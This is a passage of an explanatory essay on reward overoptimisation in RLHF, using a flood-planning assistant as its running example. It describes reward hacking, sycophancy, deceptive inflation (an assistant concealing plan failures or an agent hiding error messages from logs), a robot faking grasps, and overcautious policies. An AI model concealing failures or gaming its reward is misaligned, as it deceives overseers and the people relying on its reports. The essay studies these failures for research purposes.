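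*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model answers, receives a written critique, and answers again with the critique in view. Both answers are scored, and the first is credited with its own score plus a discounted share of the second answer's score. In one version, the model also learns to predict the feedback it received, and it writes its own critique and uses it to make another attempt. This matters because nobody will supply critiques once the model is deployed.

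A panel member in the town could write that the plan ignores residents without cars. The assistant's next attempt would probably include them, for example by adding buses, and if it scored higher, the update would reinforce that addition. The critique would then have led the assistant to a kind of plan it had not been trying, which no score could have done.

### Only what the system tries

A policy gradient can only reinforce what appears in the trials. If none of the four reports includes buses for the care home, the scores can't show the algorithm that buses would have been better, even if every member of the panel would have welcomed them. Suppose the assistant includes buses in one of every 1,000 trials on average. With four trials per task, it will go through about 250 tasks on average before buses first appear, and there is a two-in-three chance that they won't appear in the first 100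 tasks.

The model's abilities before reinforcement learning therefore matter. Cursor tested this by giving a smaller model three amounts of further training on code, then running identical reinforcement learning on each version. Versions that were better at predicting code earned higher reward after the same number of steps.

Researchers disagree about how far trial and error can take a model beyond its starting point. Several papers argue that it mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. One way to test this is to give the model K attempts at each problem and count only the best. If training only makes the model more reliable, its average score should rise while its best-of-K score stays flat. Cursor found that both scores rose for Composer 2, on problems held back from training and on Cursor's own benchmark, and concluded that training had widened the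 range of problems the model could solve.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the pessimistic view, but it isn't conclusive. A solution the original model would have found once in 10,000 attempts will almost never show up in a best-of-K test with a small K, so the test can't distinguish a new solution from a very rare one. Progress can also build on itself. Once second routes are common, more reports will include the road the buses would need, and a plan that was once extremely unlikely may then require only one unusual choice.

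Unwanted behaviour spreads in the same way. During training, Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such behaviour and added rewards to discourage it. The team could do this because the behaviour was easy to see in the output.

### A penalty for moving away

The usual guard against overoptimisation, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain, is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Training then maximises

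average reward − λ × KL(new policy, old policy)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers the old policy rarely gave. The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a small λ lets the policy change a lot.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, because otherwise training could still improve the policy. This requires reward − λ × ln(new probability / old probability) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

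new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to", and a final division makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward would be. All other answers gain or lose according to their reward.

The formula also makes it possible to skip the reward model. Solved for an answer's reward, it gives λ × ln(new probability / old probability) plus a constant, which cancels when two answers to the same task are compared. Liu, Shi and Sun describe how Direct Preference Optimization puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and fits the policy directly to people's choices. This is simpler and takes less compute, but the basic version learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the model doesn't make new attempts as it improves.

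### How a small error grows

Suppose 10% of the assistant's reports overclaim, for instance by presenting a plan as reliable when it failed in two scenarios. The other 90% are frank about such failures. The two kinds are otherwise equally good, but the reward model gives the overclaiming ones 1 point too many. The formula then multiplies the old share of overclaiming reports by exp(1/λ) and leaves the frank ones as they were. At λ = 0.5 the factor is e², or 7.39, so the new share is

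(0.10 × 7.39) / (0.10 × 7.39 + 0.90) = 0.45

The result for other values of λ follows in the same way:

| λ | Factor exp(1/λ) | Share of reports that overclaim | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% | 1.58 |

The error in the score is 1 point in every row, which corresponds to 73% of evaluators choosing an overclaiming report over an equally good frank one. At λ = 0.25, that preference raises the share of reports that overclaim from 10% to 86%. A much weaker preference can have the same effect if the penalty is also weaker. If evaluators choose the overclaiming report 55% of the time, the difference in reward is only 0.20, but at λ = 0.05 the share also rises to 86%.

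This happens only if the panel's error is consistent. If the panel overrated the style on some tasks and underrated it on others, with no pattern the assistant could pick up, the average reward for overclaiming would be zero and its share would stay near 10%. The calculation doesn't assume that the assistant knows anything about the panel. Whether trained systems also come to aim at the score is a separate question.

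Raising λ would limit overclaiming, but it would limit good changes just as much, because a report that earns an extra point for finding a safer route gets the same factor as one that earns it by overclaiming.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if a behaviour starts with a share p, the increase in its share is proportional to p × (1 − p) times a difference in averages. The difference is the average of exp(reward / λ) for answers that show the behaviour, minus the average for answers that don't. When p is close to zero, the share increases very little. At λ = 0.5, a style that starts at 0.1% instead of 10% reaches only 0.7%.

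Because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores, the rule can make a behaviour more common even when it scores worse on average. Suppose frank reports all score 0, while nine in ten overclaiming reports score −1 and the tenth is written in a style that the reward model scores at +2. Overclaiming reports then average −0.7. At λ = 2 their share falls from 10% to 8%, but at λ = 0.5 it rises from 10% to 38%, and nearly all of them are in the high-scoring style. A developer who tested the reward model on average scores, or who trained only gently, would not have seen this increase.

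Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that went along with the mistake scored higher on average than the corrections.

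They then let a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, which favours high-scoring behaviour without further training. Picking from more replies made the chosen reply more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more accurate on the others. This supports the claim that errors in the reward determine which way behaviour moves. It is weaker evidence about how far training moves behaviour, since selecting among finished replies doesn't change the policy, and the formula describes an optimum that real training only approximates. They did find that the model was more sycophantic after training with PPO than before, as the theory predicts.

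## What happens as the loop is repeated?

The calculation of how overclaiming spreads kept the reward model's error fixed at 1 point while the policy changed. In practice the error usually grows during training, because the reward model learned from reports the assistant wrote at the start, and training moves the assistant further from writing reports like those.

### Reports that nobody judged

The town's reward model gives credit for maps. Suppose the early flood reports contained at most one map. The reward model then has no examples from which to learn that a second map adds little, or that five maps leave no room on the two pages for the bus timetable. The assistant adds a second map, gets a higher score and tries a third. By the time it includes five, the reward model is scoring reports unlike any that a person has judged.

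*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same problem with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher. The OpenAI researchers had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

The data also includes few high-quality outputs. *RLHF Deciphered* points out that the first judgements cover outputs of the initial model, most of which deserve low scores. The reward model therefore has little data for telling a good report from an excellent one, although training pushes the policy towards that range.

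*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to detect when a policy is exploiting errors in its reward model, without collecting new human judgements. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, split their human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. One model supplied the rewards for training, and the other only checked the results. The two gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training model gave higher scores than the checking model, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the training model. Because both halves came from the same pool of conversations, the two models may also share errors, which this test can't detect.

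### How far training helps before it hurts

Finding the point where improvement turns into decline requires knowing the intended reward at every stage of training. Asking people that often was too expensive for Gao and colleagues, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and used the gold model to measure how good its answers were.

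The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, one formula fitted the curves well:

gold score = d × (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and the score counts from zero at the start. Small changes to a policy raise the KL divergence with the square of their size, so its square root behaves roughly like a distance. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

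| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1, which is 1.5 here, and the gain is gone by ln d = a/b, which is 2.5. At a KL divergence of 4, the policy has 81% of the maximum gain. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little, but training for too long can make the system worse than the original.

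Gao and colleagues chose the formula that fitted best of the several they tried. They note that it probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They interpret the two constants, a and b, in terms of the reward model's errors. Some of these errors are random noise, so a policy optimized for high scores is partly optimized for errors that happen to raise the score. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and both follow bell curves, half of every rise in the proxy score reflects no gain in quality. Such noise lowers a, but it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of b, to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

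Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. In the example, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gain from 1.79 to 3.09. Policy size mattered less. The team tried only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

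*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that skip the reward model, such as Direct Preference Optimization. The same formula described the trained policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

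### What more judgements buy

A larger set of judgements should let training go further before the decline begins. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, more data helped, but they found no simple rule for how much it helped.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose such a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They argue that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Suppose the true quality of reports follows a bell curve. The best of M reports then lies about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M reports. A limit of K on the KL divergence similarly caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. It therefore makes sense to let K grow in step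 with ln M, since a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Under this rule, extra comparisons bring little gain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500, but raises √(ln M) only from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. The KL limit should rise by ln 500, or about 6.2.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in the best gain. A plain logarithm of M did almost as well, and slightly better in two of the ten settings, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root. The team selected among finished answers or reweighted them, and left tests with human judges and with policy training to future work. Their limits on K may not apply directly to reinforcement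 learning, because Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more KL divergence than selection does to achieve the same gain.

### Going back to the evaluators

The usual remedy is to have evaluators judge what the trained system now produces. The developer adds these judgements to the old ones, refits the reward model and trains the system again. When Christiano and colleagues left out this step, their Pong player kept rallies going for ever.

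Bai and colleagues repeated the loop about once a week. Crowdworkers talked with the latest models and chose between two answers at each turn. Because these models had learned to score highly, they gave the kind of answers that the earlier data lacked. The team then fitted new reward models to all the data and used them to train new policies. Training also tends to make a model's answers more alike, which gives evaluators less to choose between, so the team gave the crowdworkers several versions of the assistant at once.

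Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained without the cycle. The newer assistants also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the comparison was not quite fair. The team therefore ran a controlled test with two policies, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One policy's data covered only early answers, while the other's was divided evenly between early answers, answers selected with a reward model, and answers from the weekly cycle. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so fresh judgements helped even when they replaced old ones.

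Two other measurements suggest that the task gets harder with each cycle. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time on early answers, 70% on selected answers and 67% on answers from the weekly cycle, because good answers are harder to tell apart. When crowdworkers rated successive versions of a policy during training, their ratings did not follow the reward model's predictions, even though the assistants were improving.

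Fresh judgements also help only if evaluators are asked for the information the developer needs. To study harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and then pick the more harmful of two answers. This produced plenty of information about bad answers but very little about excellent replies to delicate requests. Early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. In the town, a panel that only flagged dangerous plans might similarly produce an assistant that orders an evacuation at the first sign of rain. The team partly corrected the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask for the best answer in future.

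Repeating the loop takes money and time, as *RLHF Deciphered* notes. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies an agent that people asked to fetch and count things in a simulated house. It describes two rounds of the loop for a single task, building a tower. The team collected 55,000 sessions before the first round of training and left open how best to alternate between training and collecting data.

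### Four rounds with a simulated evaluator

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for repeated rounds, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. With k rounds, the gold score becomes

d × (a − b ln d + b ln k)

In the example, a policy that moves a distance of 4.5 with one reward model gains 1.79. If the policy covers the same distance in four rounds, with the developer refitting the reward model between them, the gain is 4.28, because each round uses only the steep early part of the curve. If each round continued to its own peak, four rounds would gain four times as much as one. The researchers warn that the formula must fail if the rounds become too short, and they hadn't tested its assumptions.

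Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of the evaluators. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the simulated evaluator chose between them. They then fitted a reward model and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated almost every variant with eight random seeds, and one with four.

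Repeating the loop clearly helped. After a single round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. When the policy restarted from its original state in every round, the fourth-round score stayed positive even at high divergences, with every method of combining the data. The gap between proxy score and gold score narrowed from round to round, but for most variants the gains levelled off after three rounds. Every variant still overoptimised slightly after the fourth round.

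The team tried three ways of using the judgements. Pooling those from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest round's judgements, or a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's worth, worked less well, and these two differed little. By the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as either alternative, so its size may explain its advantage. Bai and colleagues had shown that fresh judgements help when the total stays the same. Wolf and colleagues add that a developer should keep the old ones too.

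Where the policy starts each round mattered at least as much. Restarting from the original policy was the safest. This discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds, including unwanted behaviour, but the pooled judgements carry the useful information over to the next reward model. Continuing from the previous round's policy gave the worst results. Policies that overoptimised again in the second round did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the outputs. The algorithm can only reinforce outputs the policy produces, so it can improve the policy very little once those outputs stop varying much.

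A compromise was to start each round from a policy made by averaging the weights of the previous round's starting and final policies. Results improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover. For the town, this suggests that if a round of training produces an assistant that focuses far too much on maps, it is better to retrain the original assistant with an improved reward model than to try to fix the current one.

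An important limit of these results is that the simulated evaluator can't be fooled, because its preferences count as right by definition. It also applies the same standard in the fourth round as in the first. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own design, and give the example of people choosing an answer that only appears to match what they want.

In the town, fresh judgements would stop the reward model from overrating maps. But the panel would still prefer a report that leaves out the flooded bridge, and a better reward model would learn that mistake more exactly. So the experiments show that repetition reduces the errors of reward models, but not that it reduces the errors of people.

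### Why a penalty is not enough

It would be much cheaper to collect judgements once and use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point than to repeat the loop. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty only made the policy stop moving away from that point earlier. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight at only 0.001 and thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

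Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether the penalty works depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the assistant writes its usual reports most of the time, but in a share 10/t of cases it writes one that the reward model overrates by t points. The average reward then rises by about 10, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence depends on how rare such reports were before training, as this calculation shows:

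| Size of the error, t | Share of reports after training | KL divergence if the old share was 1/t² | KL divergence if the old share was e^(−t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

The distribution of errors is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error shrinks only like 1/t². The policy can then gain its 10 points, or 1,000, with almost no KL divergence by making its errors rarer and more extreme. Nearly all its reports would be no better than before, so the intended reward would hardly change. If the chance shrinks exponentially, the distribution is light-tailed, and gaining the 10 points still takes a KL divergence of about 10.

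The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring on this point. Kwa and colleagues examined two public ones and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched one of them for text with an unusually high score. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and add less than 0.03 points of reward. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

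Light-tailed errors alone don't ensure real gains. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty permits large real gains if the errors are also independent of true quality. But the gold score fell in experiments by Gao and colleagues, which shouldn't have happened if both conditions held. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related.

They give an example in which the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. True quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model errs only on middling reports, those within 1 point of the average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 2. About one report in 190 is middling but scores above 5, while only one in 3.5 million has a true quality above 5. A policy trained to get very high scores will therefore produce middling reports that the reward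 model overrates.

### Small changes that add up

The penalty has another weakness in tasks with many steps. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour, as when high average speed in a traffic simulator usually means short journeys. They call it reward hacking when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. In the simulator, self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely.

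In a simulator of diabetes care, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy by the usual measure, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. But the small reductions added up, and the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and in what it does there.

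They also replaced the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the average under the new policy of the ratio between new and old frequencies, minus 1. A situation that has become 1,000 times as common counts for ln 1,000, or 6.9, in the KL average and for 999 in the chi-squared one. This version comes with a guarantee. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and gains are in standard deviations, then

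true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the proxy gain is below 0.6, a positive true gain is not guaranteed.

The researchers compared the penalties in several settings where they knew the true reward, or had a larger reward model to represent it. Higher numbers are better, and those for traffic and insulin are in thousands:

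| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty worked far better than none, but the usual KL penalty brought no meaningful improvement over the starting policy in the pandemic and insulin simulators. For single answers from a language model, penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent, so only the change of formula could matter, and its effect was small. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between the penalties to grow as language models hold longer conversations and use tools. The flood assistant chooses forty scenarios one after another, so it is already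 closer to the insulin case.

These figures probably overstate how well all the penalties work. Each comes from the penalty strength that worked best, which a developer can't identify without knowing the true reward. The guarantee has a similar limitation, since nobody can calculate r for an evacuation plan without knowing its true reward.

### Several reward models at once

Another defence is to score each output with an ensemble, which is a group of reward models. The developer can train the policy on their average score or on the lowest score any of them gives. The policy then gains little from an error that only one of them makes.

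Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds into an ensemble. With the smaller models, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the models' weights significantly improved on using the latest reward model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did much better, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling all the judgements. Neither clearly surpassed pooling, and an ensemble requires running several models for every output during training.

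An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. A dozen reward models fitted to the same early reports would all have learned to give higher scores to reports with maps, and none would have been trained on a report with five maps.

### Improving a draft within one session

Overoptimisation can also occur when nobody changes the model's weights. An assistant can write n drafts, score each with a reward model and hand over the best one. Gao and colleagues studied this method, known as best-of-n sampling, alongside reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score followed a slightly different formula:

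gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, the gain peaks at about 43 drafts and disappears at about 180,000. The decline is slow because the same unchanged policy writes each draft independently, and the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of drafts.

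Revising a draft after feedback could reach the same result in fewer attempts, because each version starts from the last. Suppose an official comments that the flood report sounds alarming. The assistant softens the paragraph on the two scenarios in which the plan fails, and the official's next comment is more positive, so it softens the paragraph again. After a few more exchanges, the report no longer mentions the failures, and the official is pleased with it. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. During use, the model responds to feedback in its context, without any update to its weights, in a way that raises its score or approval but damages the real goal.

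The usual safeguards don't apply to this kind of loop. A KL penalty in training limits changes to the weights, which stay the same here, and a developer refits the reward model between rounds of training, not between drafts. The closest equivalent to restarting from the original policy would be to give the task to a new session that hasn't seen the comments and compare its report with the revised one. The town can't use the best-of-n experiments to decide how many revisions are safe, because those experiments chose among independent drafts, whereas each revision builds on the last.

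## What goes wrong when evaluators see only a report?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to judge depth (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

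People misjudged the robot, as they had the report that left out the flooded bridge, so new comparisons would only have confirmed the mistake. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the evaluators watched from a single viewpoint and that the robot never learned the fine motor skills needed for grasping.

The white lines worked because the researchers knew what the clips left out. A town panel with a two-page flood report is worse off because it doesn't know whether anything is missing, let alone whether the omission concerns a bridge or a care home.

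### How good a trial looks

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what training does when evaluators see only part of a trial. They were thinking of ordinary products such as ChatGPT, whose users could rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model had read. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such ratings.

Most of their assumptions favour the method. There is one evaluator with stable values, the supply of comparisons is unlimited, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The only handicap is that the evaluator sees an observation of the trial, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. A trial then looks as good as the average of everything the evaluator thinks may have happened:

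apparent reward = sum over possible events of (believed probability × intended reward)

The evaluator's choices depend on differences in apparent reward. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns the apparent reward exactly, up to a constant, and training maximises it. Direct Preference Optimization has the same problem because it fits the policy to the same choices.

Suppose the flood assistant tests its final plan against a severe flood. A plan that passes is worth +1. A failure that the report discloses is worth 0, because the panel can still act on it, and a concealed failure is worth −1. Reports on successful plans usually don't mention the test either, so silence can mean success or a concealed failure. If the panel takes silence to mean success with probability q, a silent report looks worth

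q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

A disclosed failure looks worth 0, so concealing it makes the report look better whenever q is above one half. At q = 0.7, for instance, a report that mentions no failure looks worth 0.4.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error is how far a trial's apparent reward exceeds its intended reward, and the underestimation error is how far it falls short. Each is zero otherwise. At q = 0.7, the panel overestimates a concealed failure by 1.4 and underestimates a silent success by 0.6.

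The assistant can also gain by correcting an underestimate. Suppose it can prove a success by filling a page with test results. This leaves no room for the bus timetable and lowers the plan's intended reward from 1 to 0.5. The panel sees both the success and the missing timetable, so it values the report at 0.5, which is still better than the 0.4 for a silent success. If 60% of plans pass the test, the possible policies compare as follows:

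| Successful plans | Failed plans | Intended reward | Apparent reward | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | Disclosed | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Silent | Concealed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Proven | Disclosed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Proven | Concealed | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0 |

Of the four policies, the one that proves its successes and conceals its failures looks best but is the worst.

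Lang and colleagues define the two faults by comparison with a reference policy, which here is the honest, brief policy in the top row. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent reward than the reference. It shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower intended reward than the reference. The policy in the bottom row shows both.

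Lang and colleagues follow a definition by which a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive.

Overjustification is less obviously a fault, since the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues give the analogy of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan the next steps. The adviser would learn more if the student spent the whole hour on last week's work, but they would have no time left to plan.

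No level of trust leads the panel to the right policy in this example. Concealment is advantageous when q is above 0.5, and proof is advantageous when q is below 0.75, so every value of q encourages at least one of them.

### Why at least one of them must appear

The main theorem compares a policy with the highest possible apparent reward to one with the highest possible intended reward. If neither policy is also best by the other measure, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

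The proof is short. An evaluator can't overestimate and underestimate the same trial, so for every trial

apparent reward − intended reward = overestimation error − underestimation error

The same equation holds for a policy's averages. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower intended reward than the truly best policy, so the left-hand side is larger. In the table it grows from −0.36 in the top row to 0.56 in the bottom row. The right-hand side can grow only if the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation, because the apparent reward is also higher. A fall in underestimation is overjustification, because the intended reward is lower.

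This mostly just sorts failures into two kinds and rules out a third within the model. It doesn't predict how large the errors will be or whether real training will reach the best-looking policy.

However, a developer can't conclude from the evaluator's errors alone that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the evaluator overrates the best action because its result looks like that of an even better one. In another case, the best action loses to a worse one because its result looks like a disaster. A town might have the same problem if the safest plan kept hospital patients on the upper floors. In a report, that plan could look identical to one that left out the hospital. Training would then favour a mediocre plan that nobody could mistake for a disaster.

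### Hidden error messages and long logs

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a computer, and the evaluator sees only the log. Installing graphics drivers earns 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on a graphics card, which earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can keep a failure out of the log by adding a short command that discards error messages. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses a further r points.

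After a hidden failure, the log is identical to that of an agent that stopped once it had installed the drivers. If the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability p, this log looks worth 1 − p × (5 + r). A visible failure is worth −4, including the point for the drivers. Hiding therefore pays whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. An evaluator could be 80% sure that the agent is hiding something and still reward it for doing so, because an open failure scores so badly.

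Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and take its 1 point. An evaluator who sees a 90% chance that the resulting log hides a failure values it at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. To look best to the evaluator, the agent therefore has to engage in overjustification, which here means attempting an installation that will probably fail just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

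No level of suspicion gives the right result when the chance of success is above zero but below one third. Attempting the installation with errors hidden always looks better than stopping, because it produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

A related example involves installing NumPy, a package for numerical computing. By default, a successful installation adds nothing to the log. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the evaluator dislikes the long output. A suspicious evaluator still leads the agent to use detailed logging. With a trusting evaluator, the agent does best by skipping the installation, because the evaluator assumes that the installation succeeded without leaving a log entry.

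The incentive also applies to events the agent didn't cause. For example, some trials start badly by chance, and the evaluator finds out only if the agent takes a valuable extra step. Training can then favour skipping that step.

To check the formulas, Lang and colleagues simulated an evaluator whose beliefs they could set. They fitted rewards to its choice probabilities over all 28 pairs of possible trials, then computed the best policy for those rewards. In the CUDA example, the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the results matched the predictions in all but four of the settings they tried. These experiments confirm the algebra, but they involved no human evaluators or language models, so they don't show how often such behaviour arises in practice.

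### Could evaluators simply correct for it?

An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. If the panel knew that the assistant stays silent about every result, it would put the probability of success at 60% and value a silent report at 0.2, which is the policy's true average. It would also know that the honest and brief policy averages 0.60, and could prefer that policy.

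Lang and colleagues prove this result in general but call its assumptions unrealistic. Training makes them harder to meet, because the policy changes after evaluators have given their ratings. If the assistant learns to prove every success and conceal every failure, silence always means failure, but the reward model will still score it at 0.4 until the developer collects new ratings.

Evaluators also cannot always fix the problem by choosing their ratings strategically. Suppose the assistant has two methods for planning the eastern route, and they normally produce identical reports even though one method is much better. The better method occasionally breaks down and yields a simpler plan, which the panel can recognise. No set of ratings then leads to the better method. If the panel rates the identical reports above the simpler plan, training favours the worse method, because it never breaks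 down. If the panel rates them below the simpler plan, training favours that plan.

### What the ratings can still show

A developer who knows what evaluators believe can use those beliefs to interpret their ratings. Lang and Forré (2025) illustrate this with the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If an evaluator praises a clip because they believe the hand has grasped the ball, the developer can conclude that grasping is good and reward real grasps from then on.

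This sometimes recovers the intended reward, but often leaves several possibilities. Suppose the developer knows that the panel takes silence to mean success 70% of the time. If S is the worth of a silent success and C that of a concealed failure, both measured against a disclosed failure, the ratings show only that

0.7 × S + 0.3 × C = 0.4

The true values, S = 1 and C = −1, fit this equation, but so do S = −2 and C = 6. An assistant trained on the second pair would gain by producing bad plans and concealing their failures. More ratings of silent reports can't show which pair is correct. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the ratings leave undetermined.

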